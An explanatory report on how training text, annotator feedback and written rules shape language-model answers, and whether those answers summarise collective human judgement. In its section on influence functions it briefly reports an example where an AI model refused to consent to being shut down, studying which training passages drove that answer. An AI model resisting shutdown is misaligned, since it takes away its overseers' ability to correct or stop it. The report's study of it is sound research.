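# How training data and human feedback make language models reflect collective human judgement

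## What does it mean to call a model's answer a summary of human judgement?

A large language model is a computer program that generates text. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude run on such models. Companies build them in two broad phases. The model first learns from a very large body of text that many people wrote, and the company then adjusts it until its answers tend to please human raters or fit rules that people wrote. Because human judgement enters in both phases, some philosophers, social scientists and AI researchers see a model's answer as a summary of what many people have judged or said. This report calls this view the summary reading. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) hold a version of it in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, where they liken large models to markets and elections.

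Suppose a healthy man of sixty asks a chatbot whether he should have a PSA test, which measures a protein in the blood that often rises with prostate cancer. The chatbot replies that the test can catch a dangerous cancer early, but that it also finds many slow-growing ones that would never have harmed him. It adds that treatment for those can leave a man incontinent or impotent, and advises him to talk to his doctor. Doctors wrote some of the training text behind this answer, but so did patients on forums, journalists, and clinics that sell the test. Workers whom the company paid to compare answers may have favoured the balanced tone. The advice to see a doctor may come partly from a company policy on medical questions, which a few employees drafted. Working out whose judgement the answer reflects requires some idea of what each stage of training adds.

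### From raw text to an answer

The first stage is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in its corpus. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* illustrates the task with the sentence "Instead of turning left, she turned ___". The model's early guesses are close to random. After each one, the training procedure slightly changes the numbers inside the model, called weights, to make the word the writer actually used more probable. After many repetitions, the model gives a high probability to "right" and some probability to "around" and "back". The software that produces an answer picks among these continuations partly at random, so the same question can get different answers.

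Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5, a model released in July 2026, was trained on more than ten trillion tokens. They came from web pages, public and licensed datasets, software code, printed works that the company acquired, the chats of users who allowed it, and text that other AI models had generated. Companies also remove some material before training. OpenAI, for example, filters out material such as hate speech, adult content and spam. The model therefore learns from a selection of writers, which depends partly on who publishes online and partly on the choices of the company's staff.

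Pretraining produces a base model, which *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) calls "a highly capable but hardly useful completion engine". Given the question about the PSA test, a base model might continue with a second question, a reply from a worried brother, or a paragraph from a hospital leaflet, because all of these follow such questions in real text. *Grown from us*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, calls what the model has learned at this point "the space of voices", in which no single person's voice dominates.

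Post-training is everything done after pretraining to turn the base model into an assistant. It usually begins with supervised training, in which people write requests with good answers and the model learns to imitate the answers. These examples teach it the form of a conversation, in which a question is followed by a reply that addresses it. There are far fewer examples than pretraining documents, so each person who writes them has much more influence on the model than the average web author.

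*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that qualities such as politeness, tone and harmlessness are difficult to capture in a single example of a correct response. Companies therefore also ask annotators, people paid or invited to judge the model's output, to compare several answers to the same request. Anthropic's *Notice On Model Training* (2024), since replaced, listed the criteria as quality, helpfulness, safety and accuracy. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 says the company still engages workers through data-work platforms to select preferred answers, among other tasks. The records of annotators' choices are called preference data.

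Annotators cannot read every answer that a model produces during training, so engineers fit a second model, the reward model, to the preference data. Given any request and answer, it returns a score that estimates how much annotators would have liked the answer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the main model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Some newer methods skip the reward model and train the main model directly on the comparisons. In either case, the annotators' preferences also influence answers to many questions they never saw. If they tended to prefer balanced answers about back pain and blood pressure, the model is likely to give a balanced answer about PSA tests too, even if no annotator ever read a question about them.

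Written rules can supply feedback too. Anthropic trains its models towards *Claude's Constitution*, a long statement of the values and behaviour it wants, which according to the document itself plays "a crucial role in our training process". Amanda Askell wrote most of it and Joe Carlsmith wrote significant parts, with contributions from colleagues and several Claude models. The document also provides for more specific company guidelines on subjects such as medical advice. The 2024 notice gives an example of a rule replacing an annotator. Under one principle in use at the time, the model had to choose whichever response was "most respectful of everyone's privacy". The judgement in such a case comes from the few people who chose the rule, although the model applies it with a sense of "respectful" that it learned from everybody's writing.

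The newest large addition is training on verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the result, such as a proof checker for proofs or a test suite for code. The model makes many attempts at a problem, and training strengthens whatever led to the successful ones. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted by Willison (2025), called this the "de facto new major stage" of 2025. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to these methods, reports that developers working on reasoning and on agents (models that carry out tasks in many steps) often skip preference training. It also notes that reinforcement learning reshapes attempts the model already makes, so it can't help where the model never makes a useful one. Human text therefore still matters, because the first attempts come from it. But whether an attempt succeeds doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, except that somebody had to write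 the test. No such program exists for the man's question about the PSA test, so a model's answer to it depends more on text, annotators and rules.

### What "collective judgement" can mean

Even if the chatbot's reply summarises a judgement that many people help to make, a group can hold a judgement in more than one sense, and these senses can conflict.

In an invented poll, a hundred adults rate the proposal that a healthy man of sixty should have the test, from 0 (certainly not) to 10 (certainly), with 5 as neutral. Sixty of them answer 6 and forty answer 1. The majority view is in favour, by sixty to forty. The average opinion is 4, which leans against, because the opponents feel more strongly than the supporters. Nobody answered 4. The whole spread of answers gives a better picture of opinion, since it shows a large group mildly for the test and a smaller group firmly against it.

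Chatbots that summarised the same hundred people in these three ways would give different advice. One that expressed the majority view would give every man who asked a mild yes. One that expressed the average would give them all a lukewarm no. One that reproduced the spread, answering afresh each time, would tell about six men in ten to have the test and warn the other four against it.

Doctors may hold yet another view. Suppose specialists who know the trials mostly agree that the test should not be offered to every man, but that a man should be able to have it if he still wants it once he understands the possible harms. This expert consensus rests on their knowledge of the evidence, not on how many people share it. The chatbot's reply to the man of sixty comes closest to this position. A reader who took the reply as a report of public opinion would be wrong about the public, and could not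 tell this from its wording.

Human judgement can also mean what people would conclude after hearing the evidence and discussing it, which can differ sharply from what they tell a pollster. *Involving a Citizens' Jury in Decisions on Individual Screening for Prostate Cancer* describes a panel of lay people who spent two days considering this test. Most of them had favoured it beforehand, including all the men. After questioning experts and deliberating, the jury advised the health service against using the test to screen individual men aged 55 to 69, and support among the male jurors fell to 12%. Some of that change may have come from the organisers asking jurors to consider the common interest rather than decide for themselves as patients. The experts involved also raised concerns about how representative the jurors were and how balanced the information was. A considered judgement is harder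 to establish than a poll result because it depends on who takes part and what they hear. Still, many people may hope a chatbot will give them the view they would reach themselves if they had the time.

The philosopher Steve Coyne argues in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) that an annotator's verdict can be evidence about a fact or about what a community believes. If the question is factual, disagreement among annotators is mostly error, and there is a case for taking the majority's answer and dropping the rest. If the question is, for example, what the community finds offensive, the disagreement is part of what is being measured, and reporting percentages is more faithful than reporting a single verdict. The PSA question contains both kinds. Whether screening reduces deaths is a factual question for specialists. But whether a smaller chance of dying of cancer is worth a risk of impotence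 depends on what a man values, and a urologist has no special standing to decide that for him.

### Three claims in one

The summary reading also makes three separate claims about the model itself. The source claim is that the content of the model's answers comes from people. The pooling claim is that training combines what people contributed by something like a vote or an average. Owain Evans suggests in *How do LLMs give truthful answers?* that this happens for at least some answers. The trust claim is that the result therefore deserves some of the trust that people give to a group's judgement.

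Any of these claims can be true when another is false, but they are easy to confuse because the word "summary" fits them all. A library satisfies the source claim without pooling anything. A poll of people who have all read the same false headline pools their views accurately, but its result shouldn't be trusted on the subject of that headline. A model might deserve considerable trust on programming questions because a machine checked its work during training, which has little to do with pooling people's views.

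The evidence that bears on the source claim is mostly about where training material came from. It includes inventories of the corpus, estimates of how much of it other models generated, records of who wrote the examples and the rules, and methods that trace a particular answer back to the documents that influenced it. The claim is easy to accept loosely but harder to make exact. OpenAI reports that it increasingly uses synthetic data, which is generated by models. Such text comes from people only indirectly, through whatever the earlier model learned. A correct proof by a method that appears nowhere in human writing would be a more direct exception. An inventory that lists only types of source is also not enough to settle the narrower question of whether "people" means humanity at large or a particular set of writers and annotators.

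Testing the pooling claim requires evidence about both the training procedure and the finished model. The quantity that a training procedure tries to minimise is known, so one can work out mathematically whether the best possible result would be an average, a majority verdict or something else. That calculation doesn't show how the finished model produces its answers. Millière and Buckner warn against what they call the redescription fallacy, the inference that because pretraining rewards next-token prediction, predicting tokens is all that the finished model does. It would be a similar mistake to infer that a model tallies its sources because a perfect fit to the training data would look like a tally. The model might instead repeat a single prominent page, or work step by step towards a conclusion that none of its sources contains. Researchers can compare the proportions in a model's answers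 with those in a survey, but a model could match a population's opinions for some other reason. Stronger evidence comes from changing how many training documents support an answer and checking whether the model's answer shifts to match.

The trust claim needs a different test, which depends on the kind of collective judgement the answer is supposed to express. An average of many guesses is trustworthy when the guessers err in different directions, so that their mistakes cancel. Specialists are trustworthy when they examine the evidence and correct one another, and a vote has authority partly because everyone had a say. These reasons for trusting a group extend to a model's answer only if the feature that justified the trust survives training. On factual questions, researchers can check this fairly directly by measuring how often the model is right, and whether it is right more often than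 the individuals it learned from. They can also check calibration, the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right, and look for correlated errors, mistakes that many people or models make on the same questions and that pooling cannot remove. Questions of value have no answer key, so the relevant evidence concerns whose views went in and how much weight they received. High scores on medical examinations would give the man of sixty a reason to believe what the chatbot tells him about the harms of treatment, but much less reason to adopt its view of whether those harms are worth risking.

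## How does predicting text combine what many authors wrote?

Pretraining is the easiest place to start testing the pooling claim, because the quantity it minimises can be worked out by hand. Suppose a corpus contains many passages in which someone asks the same question, and the reply is A in 70% of them, B in 20% and C in 10%. Given the question, the model divides its probability among the three replies. Training then penalises the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the reply the author actually wrote. This penalty is close to zero when that probability is near one, and grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.

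Researchers call the average penalty cross-entropy. With q standing for the model's probabilities, it is here

−(0.7 ln q_A + 0.2 ln q_B + 0.1 ln q_C).

A model that put 98% on A and 1% on each of the others would have an average penalty of 1.40, because its penalty would be 4.6 on three passages in ten. A model that gave each reply a third would average 1.10. Probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10% bring the average down to 0.80, and no other division does as well. If q_A and q_B are the model's probabilities for A and B, moving a little probability from A to B lowers the average penalty by 0.2/q_B per unit moved, through the passages that say B, and raises it by 0.7/q_A, through those that say A. These changes cancel only when the ratio of q_A to q_B is 70 to 20. The same reasoning applies to every pair of replies, so the average penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the frequencies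 in the text.

Real models only approach this target. Few questions occur many times in the same words, so a model has to apply what it learned from similar contexts, which it does better in some contexts than in others. According to an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, training for good average performance improves accuracy in common situations but reduces it in rare ones.

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, measured how closely small models match the frequencies in their training text. The text contained 5,000 maths problems, each of which appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that matched frequencies exactly would give the correct solution half of the probability it divided between that solution and all the possible wrong ones. When the wrong solutions followed one consistent false rule,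 the correct ones received between 43.5% and 48.8%, and most of the shortfall arose because the false solutions were slightly shorter. When the errors were random, the largest model in the main experiment, with 86 million weights, gave the correct solution 59%, while three smaller models did not favour correct solutions. Frequency matching is therefore a good first approximation, at least for models this small, but errors without a pattern can lose some of their share. A mistake that many authors make in the same way mostly keeps its share, although one false rule that affected only a single multiplication did lose some of its share.

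### From frequencies to an answer

Before the software draws an answer from these probabilities, it adjusts them with a setting called temperature, T. It raises each probability to the power 1/T and then divides by the total, so that the results again add up to 100%:

new p_i = p_i^(1/T) / (sum of p_j^(1/T) over all replies j).

At T = 0.5 the exponent is 2. Squaring 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 gives 0.49, 0.04 and 0.01, which add up to 0.54. Dividing each square by 0.54 gives about 91%, 7% and 2%.

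| Temperature | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 52% | 28% | 20% |
| 1 | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 91% | 7% | 2% |
| close to 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The same trained model can thus express different kinds of collective judgement at different temperatures, but no temperature produces an average of A, B and C. At a temperature of 1, repeated answers reproduce the spread of replies in the text. Near zero, every user gets the most common reply, which is more accurate only if that reply tends to be right.

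The software applies temperature to one token at a time, so in longer answers a low temperature favours the most common wording at each step, which may not express the most common judgement. For example, the authors who favour A might open their replies in seven different ways, each with 10% of the probability, while everyone who favours B begins with "No". The most probable first word would then be "No", at 20%, and at a temperature near zero the model would give the minority's answer every time.

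### Text is counted, not people

The 70% in the example is a share of passages, so a man who wrote fifty forum posts about his PSA result counts roughly fifty times as much as a man who wrote one, and someone who had the test but never wrote about it does not count at all. Durt, Froese and Fuchs, in *Large Language Models and the Patterns of Human Language Use*, note that models learn only from writing and transcripts of speech, although most of the world's languages have no written form.

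Developers then change the counts. The technical report for *K2-V2* (2025), an openly documented model, gives the rule its developers used for copied web pages. A page found only once counts once. A page with two to five copies counts three times, one with up to a hundred copies five times, one with up to a thousand eight times, and anything more common ten times. If 2,000 clinics had copied the same leaflet on prostate screening to their websites, it would count ten times instead of 2,000. The developers treated copying as an indirect sign of quality and chose the numbers by rule of thumb and small experiments.

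Two collections of web pages supply about 57% of the model's pretraining text. Pages with copies make up almost two thirds of that web text, but would have made up roughly a third if each page had counted once. Papers from four scholarly collections supply about 4.4% of the whole pretraining mix. A specialist consensus that appears mainly in journals therefore starts with a small share of the text, though leaflets, news reports and encyclopedia articles that repeat it may increase that share.

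The team behind the open model *Olmo 3* decided how much text to take from each topic and separately repeated documents it rated higher in quality, according to its 2025 report. In the team's comparisons, repeating good documents consistently did better than simply discarding poor ones. Both teams were looking for text that would make a better model, whereas a pollster wants to represent a population and would bias the results by counting the more articulate respondents several times.

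An organisation that publishes through many outlets can also have more influence on what a model learns, especially on the subjects it cares about. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, searched the open web corpus CulturaX for text that Chinese state bodies had scripted or curated. Such text matched 1.64% of the Chinese-language documents, and the share was as high as 24% among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions. The larger figure matters more when a model is asked about a Chinese leader, because the model learns what text tends to follow in similar contexts.

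The same team then tested whether more such text changes the answers. They continued the pretraining of Llama 2, Meta's openly available model, on state-coordinated media. After as few as 6,400 documents, the model's answers to political questions in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's in nearly 80% of comparisons. This comes close to the evidence that the pooling claim needs, because the researchers changed the training text and measured the effect on the answers. It doesn't show what the same documents would do if scattered through trillions of tokens, because the model received them all together at the end of its training. Commercial models have absorbed some of this material, since they completed distinctive state-media phrases between 3% and 10% of the time when given the first half. Messing, one of the team, later found substantially higher rates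 in newer models.

### How the prompt selects the authors

All these frequencies depend on the context, which is the prompt. Suppose, with invented figures, that 80% of the patients who write about the PSA test on forums urge other men to have it, but only 20% of the clinicians who write about it do. A casually worded question resembles forum text. If nine tenths of the similar passages come from patients and one tenth from clinicians, the share in favour of the test is 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 20%, or 74%. A question in the vocabulary of a medical journal might reverse the mix of authors, and the share would drop to 26%. The share changes because the two questions resemble text from different parts of the same population, even though nobody in it has changed their mind.

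The implied speaker has the same effect. A base model that has to continue "As a urologist, I tell my patients" will give more probability to what urologists write after such words, or to what other people write when they imagine a urologist speaking. Post-training gives a chatbot the default voice of a helpful assistant, which narrows these differences but doesn't remove them. Waight and colleagues asked commercial models the same political questions in Chinese and in English. Nine annotators, who didn't know which language each answer came from, rated the Chinese answer as more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in 75.3% of comparisons. Across 37 countries, answers in the local language tended to be more favourable to the government where the press was less free. The audits can't separate the influence of training text from that of companies' changes to their models in each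 language, but together with the Llama experiment they indicate that the text is a likely cause.

What one of these groups writes can also affect answers in another group's language. In the Llama experiment, the additional Chinese documents shifted answers in other languages, most of all in those with similar writing systems. The answer to a question in Japanese may therefore depend partly on what Chinese editors published.

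### Evans's weighted vote

In 2024, Owain Evans offered an account that combines context and frequency to explain the answers a model gives without first writing out any reasoning. A chatbot can confirm that Fermat's Last Theorem is true without having gone through the proof, as can most people who have heard of it. Evans suspects that the chatbot gives this answer because it appears in Wikipedia and similar sources, to which training has given more weight. In a simplified version, adapted from a suggestion by Andrew Trask, the model has memorised its training documents and answers by a majority vote of their passages. Each passage's vote is weighted by how closely the text leading up to its answer resembles the question. Post-training for truthfulness then adds weight to passages that resemble sources of true answers.

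Experiments suggest that models weight text by signs of reliability. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) invented 1,000 people and wrote conflicting biographies of each, with different birthplaces, universities and employers. For example, one version might read like a newspaper and the other like a novel, with the same number of texts for each. After further training on both, a Llama 2 model gave the newspaper's version of a fact a higher probability in 64% of cases, compared with about 50% expected if style made no difference. When the versions differed in spelling quality, the model favored the correctly spelled one in 60% of cases.

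These preferences probably arose because a style or named source gained weight when its other statements matched most of the text. When the team added biographies in a neutral style that mostly agreed with the novels, the preference for newspapers reversed. Agreement with the majority is a sensible guide to reliability as long as most of the text is right, but it also gives more weight to sources that share a common error. The experiments were small and used invented people, and the team added the texts after pretraining, so the size of the effect in an ordinary corpus is unknown.

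Repetition can override such signs when the conflicting texts are in the prompt. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested 13 models and found that they favoured information attributed to governments and newspapers over information from individuals and social media. Repeating the less credible source's claim could reverse this preference.

Evans calls the account speculative and gives several reasons why the voting picture is incomplete. A model might recognise a plausible answer by something like an expert's intuition. It can also do some reasoning internally before it produces its first word. For example, a model can often work out whether President Eisenhower was born before George Orwell by combining two dates, even if the question never appears in the training text, though GPT-4 struggled when birth years were close together. A model might even derive an answer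 during training from facts scattered across documents, although Evans thinks this unlikely for complex scientific questions. Evans judges the voting picture inaccurate because a pure vote allows none of these, and because models can solve elementary maths problems they have never seen without writing down any steps. When a model does write out its reasoning first, the steps are more likely to determine the answer, and voting explains even less.

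Another difficulty with the weighting is that judging which passages resemble a question takes a good grasp of language, which is part of what the account was meant to explain. Evans proposes using a simpler language model to compare them, which would avoid the circularity.

### Tracing answers to training documents

The most direct test of the voting picture would be to remove a document, train the model again and compare the answers. Nobody can afford to do this for millions of documents. Influence functions, a technique from statistics, estimate the result from a single trained model. For a document z and the log-probability f of an answer, the influence is

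−∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ),

where θ stands for the model's weights. The last term, the gradient of the loss on the document, gives the direction in which the document pushes the weights. H, a matrix of second derivatives, describes how strongly the rest of the training data resists a push in each direction. The first term translates the resulting change in the weights into a change in the answer's log-probability. A score of 1 means that one more copy of the document would multiply the probability of the answer by about 2.7.

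Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, applied the method to models with up to 52 billion weights. For the eight answers whose scores they plotted, no passage reached a score of 1, and scores above 0.1 were rare. In a model with 22 billion weights, the top 1% of passages accounted for between 12% and 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the question. Many passages contributed a little and a few contributed far more, which fits a weighted vote much better than it fits a model that repeats one prominent page. But the method is biased toward this finding, because it is a linear approximation that adds up a separate contribution from each document. It would miss passages that matter only in combination.

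The content of the influential passages is harder to reconcile with a vote. In one example, an AI assistant refused to consent to being shut down. In a small model, the passages that most influenced this answer only shared words with it, such as "continue" and "existing"; one was about Israeli coalition politics. In the largest model, they shared its theme. One came from a novel in which a spaceship's computer seems reluctant to part from its crew, and another described a man close to dying in a desert. None of their authors was expressing a view on whether an AI should agree to be switched off. Order also mattered, because passages had significant influence only if phrases related to the question came before phrases related to the answer. A document that states the relevant fact in the reverse order can therefore contribute almost nothing.

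Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, found the same mismatch for plain facts. They searched all 160 billion tokens on which they had trained a model with 8 billion weights. An ordinary keyword search was better than their influence method at finding passages that stated a fact, but the passages their method chose raised the probability of the answer more than two and a half times as much when they trained the model for one more step on each. Many of these passages only strengthened a general expectation. For example, the model correctly completed a sentence saying that Alemayehu Shumye had died in Addis Ababa, but the passage the method ranked highest was about a different Alemayehu, a professor in California. The model was probably guessing a place from a name. The mismatch shrank as models grew and trained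 for longer, so larger models may rely more on text that states the fact.

Questions that need reasoning differ from questions of fact. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) ranked 5 million documents by their influence on two models' answers to factual questions and simple maths problems, then looked for the answer in the 500 most influential documents.

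| Model size | Factual questions with the answer in the top 500 | Reasoning questions with the answer in the top 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion weights | 55% | 7.4% |
| 35 billion weights | 30% | 0% |

For reasoning questions, the influential documents often showed how to do the calculation. For example, pages with code or formulas for the slope of a line helped with many slope problems, whatever the numbers. People had supplied the method, but the result didn't come from many authors giving the same answer. The 5 million documents were only a sample of the training text, so the answers might appear in rare documents outside it. Ruis and colleagues think this unlikely, partly because many worked steps did appear in the sample but weren't influential.

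Researchers disagree about how far to trust influence scores. Ruis and colleagues removed high-scoring documents from a smaller set of training data and retrained a model. Its accuracy fell more than when they removed documents at random. But Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, found that the method performed poorly in most of their tests. They blamed the approximations that large models require, uncertainty about whether training had settled and, more fundamentally, the fact that a change in a model's weights need not produce a corresponding change in its behaviour.

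Newer tools avoid some of these problems and address narrower questions. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that finds, in a few seconds, word-for-word matches between an answer and 3.2 billion training documents. In one case, a step in a correct solution to a competition maths problem appeared verbatim in the post-training data. The system's developers warn against treating a match as the cause of an answer or as evidence that the answer is correct.

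Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026), in *DataDignity*, made the test stricter by training nine models on invented encyclopedia articles, so they knew where each fact came from. They also wrote decoy articles on the same topics that left out the crucial facts. Their best method placed the true source among its top ten candidates 52% of the time, compared with 37% for the strongest ordinary search. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, adjust a model on its own answer and measure which training passages it then predicts better or worse. They report better results than earlier methods, but still call finding the most influential training data a fundamental open problem.

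## Whose judgement does human feedback add?

A company can find out who rated its model's answers because it paid them, whereas nobody can list all the web authors behind a particular answer. OpenAI described its raters in some detail for InstructGPT, a version of its model GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) report in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that about 40 contractors wrote example answers and ranked the model's attempts.

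### From the annotator's screen to the model

OpenAI found the contractors through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and Scale AI, a company that supplies labelled data. In a screening test, candidates ranked answers and flagged text that might upset people. The researchers compared the results with their own labels, looking for agreement of roughly 75% or more. They also graded the candidates' replies to sensitive requests and asked candidates which cultural groups' sensitive speech they felt able to recognise. Of the 19 contractors who answered a voluntary survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and about three quarters were under 35.

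For each request, a contractor saw four to nine answers, scored each from 1 to 7, ticked boxes for faults such as harmful advice, and ranked the answers from best to worst. Contractors had to put helpfulness to the user first when they produced training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first when they evaluated the finished models. The same careful person could therefore rank the same two answers in opposite orders under different instructions. Contractors could ask the researchers about unclear cases in a shared chat room.

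The training rankings covered about 33,000 requests. To save money, OpenAI had only one contractor judge most comparisons. The reward model then combined the contractors' judgements by finding a pattern that fitted different people's rankings of answers to different requests.

When two contractors did judge the same pair, they agreed about 73% of the time, compared with 50% if they had chosen at random. More judges per pair would have helped a little. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reports that, in an earlier project, taking the most common verdict of three annotators raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%.

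The reward model learned preferences that the contractors shared. Ouyang and colleagues divided the contractors into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time and tested them on the fifth. The models correctly predicted which response a contractor preferred 72.4% of the time for the groups they were trained on, and 69.6% of the time for the group left out. All of these contractors had passed the same screening test, so some of their shared preferences may have been the researchers' own. But the screening can't explain all of them, because a separate group that had not taken the test preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as strongly.

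Asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that nobody can predict this accurately, and listed factors such as the pumpkin's material. The researchers had told contractors to reward answers that admitted uncertainty. They suspected that contractors therefore favoured answers that hedged, and that the reward model learned this preference. They didn't test this explanation. If it is right, some of the caution in a chatbot's reply about the PSA test could have a similar origin, and would then be weak evidence of how uncertain doctors are.

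Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they had aligned the model to the contractors' preferences and, through the instructions, to "our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". Customers also had some influence because they submitted most of the requests, and OpenAI's waiting list for customers had started with its own employees.

### A larger crowd with less disagreement

More recently, the chip company NVIDIA released about 40,000 comparisons for training reward models. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) report in *HelpSteer3-Preference* that more than 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions annotated them. Annotators of science questions needed a relevant degree, and annotators of code needed experience as software engineers. For general questions, 57% of the annotators were in the United States, 17% in Britain and 11% in Canada.

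The guidelines run to several pages. Annotators rated each answer for correctness, clarity, complexity, length and overall helpfulness, and helpfulness counted most when they compared answers. If two answers seemed equally good, annotators were to slightly favour the shorter one. They could search the web but not use a chatbot. They also had to skip requests for medical, legal or financial advice, so they would not have rated an answer to the question about the PSA test.

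Unlike OpenAI in 2022, NVIDIA had three to five people judge every comparison, on a scale from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). It then removed much of the disagreement by keeping only the three scores closest to one another, discarding the comparison if even these were more than two points apart, and rounding the average of the three to a whole number.

Suppose five annotators give −2, −2, −1, 2 and 3. Their average is 0, a tie. The procedure keeps −2, −2 and −1, whose average rounds to −2, so the collection records the first answer as better. Two annotators preferred the second answer, one of them strongly, but the reward model's training data omits their scores.

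After this filtering, the annotators' agreement was very high, at 0.89 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Wang and colleagues credit strict recruitment and quality control as well as the filtering, so the figure doesn't show how often people agreed at first. They justify the removals by saying that large disagreement suggests an overly subjective task or an annotator who missed something important. Only the second reason involves a mistake, since an annotator who prefers a warmer tone isn't wrong in the way that one who overlooks a factual error is.

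The companies that managed the annotators may also have influenced their judgements. People working through Scale AI tended to express strong preferences, while those working through Translated, which handled languages other than English, more often expressed mild ones. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its annotators to judge more strongly, although the requests in other languages may also have been easier, so that the answers differed less in quality.

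### Three roles for an annotator

Whether to remove disagreement depends on the annotators' role. Coyne's distinction between evidence about facts and evidence about a community's views is part of a larger scheme of three roles. Annotators can extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to examine, or they can supply evidence the designers lack. They can also have authority, which means their decision gives the designers a reason to act even if the designers disagree with it. Each role calls for a different way of organising the work.

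| Role | Whom to recruit | What to ask | How to check the work | How to combine verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgement | People who judge as the designers would | Which answer best fits company policy? | Agreement with the designers' labels or among annotators | Usually one verdict, with dissent treated as error |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | Given what you know, is this true? | Agreement among annotators | Usually one verdict |
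| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Would most people find this offensive? | Not by agreement, since real views differ | Percentages |
| Authority | A random, representative sample | Should the system be able to produce this? | Not by agreement | Whatever is fair, with majority rule as a starting point |

Coyne classes InstructGPT as an extension of the designers' judgement, because OpenAI selected contractors for agreement with its researchers. This poses a difficulty for the summary reading, because if the contractors had agreed with the researchers perfectly, their rankings would have expressed the views of a few researchers, and hiring four hundred people instead of forty would have added no other views. In practice the contractors often disagreed, so some of their own judgement entered the rankings, but it counted as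 a flaw under the procedure.

Anthropic's early work, also from 2022, comes closer to consulting a crowd. The company let its annotators interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit, didn't select them for agreement, and hoped to benefit from the "wisdom of the crowd". Coyne treats this as an example of the evidence role. Coyne's example of the authority role is jury learning, a 2022 research method that models each annotator separately, so that a developer can decide which groups sit on the "jury" for a question, and in what proportions.

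Many projects mix the roles in ways that make them conflict. OpenAI wanted contractors who could recognise what offends different groups, yet it favoured candidates who agreed with its researchers. Anthropic wanted independent judgement but discussed hard cases with annotators in a shared channel. NVIDIA's procedure, which Coyne doesn't discuss, prioritises expertise and convergence, so it suits evidence about facts much better than matters of taste.

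Authority is the hardest role for annotators to fill. Coyne argues that a lone annotator has none. A group might acquire some if it is a random or representative sample of the population and the company agrees to be bound by the group's judgements. One objection is that annotators answer to the company that hires them, so they can't have authority over it. Coyne replies that governments create independent agencies and then don't interfere with them, and that a company could do the same. This shows that such an arrangement is possible, but a company that can rewrite the instructions or drop inconvenient ratings has not given its annotators that independence. Coyne warns that a company might then present its own choices as the crowd's and appear to shift responsibility for any harm.

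Coyne proposes collecting different kinds of judgement separately. People with medical knowledge would check whether a dosage is correct, a representative sample would say what is offensive, and the company would choose its chatbot's tone. Many annotators are still asked only which answer is better, so they have to guess whether to judge correctness, offensiveness or tone.

### How annotators' habits reach the model

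Annotators may also pass on preferences that nobody asked for. Chatbots became known for using words such as "delve", "intricate" and "underscore" far more than people do. *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that a post-trained version of Meta's Llama uses almost all of 32 such words more often than the base model does. This suggests that post-training contributes to the overuse, though not necessarily through the annotators, since post-training involves more than their feedback.

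One popular explanation is that annotators come from countries where these words are common in formal English, but nobody has substantiated it. For *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024), researchers tested whether people like the words at all. Because little is public about the real annotators, they recruited 201 people in India and showed them pairs of short scientific abstracts. In most pairs, only one version contained the words. Participants seemed to react differently to "delve" than to the other words, which left the question open. In the 2025 study, participants tended to prefer versions containing certain overused words. Neither experiment can show what the people who rated ChatGPT's or Llama's answers chose.

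Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, avoided this problem by building the habits into simulated annotators. They took pairs of answers from an existing collection and signed each answer with a first name that suggested whether the writer was a woman or a man, and black or white. Sixty simulated annotators then voted, four on each pair, based partly on the quality of the answers and partly on the names. On average they favoured women's names and names associated with black people, although a third leaned against the latter. Before training on these votes, the models signed with each kind of name about equally often.

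When two answers differed only in the name, the one with a name associated with black people won about two thirds of the annotators' votes. Two models were then trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method that skips the reward model. Both ended up signing with such a name about 99% of the time, and the share of women's names rose to 96–97%. Pretraining roughly preserves the proportions in the text, but here a moderate preference among the annotators became a nearly uniform one in the models. The annotators were simulated and their bias was strong, so real effects may be smaller.

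Ferrara and colleagues also used real comparisons by 227 people, who tended to choose longer answers. Training lengthened the smaller model's answers by an average of about 96 tokens, or a third, and the larger model's by 68. The same people favoured visible formatting, such as headings and lists, just as strongly, yet the models' use of it barely changed. A clear preference in the votes can therefore change a model's writing a lot or hardly at all.

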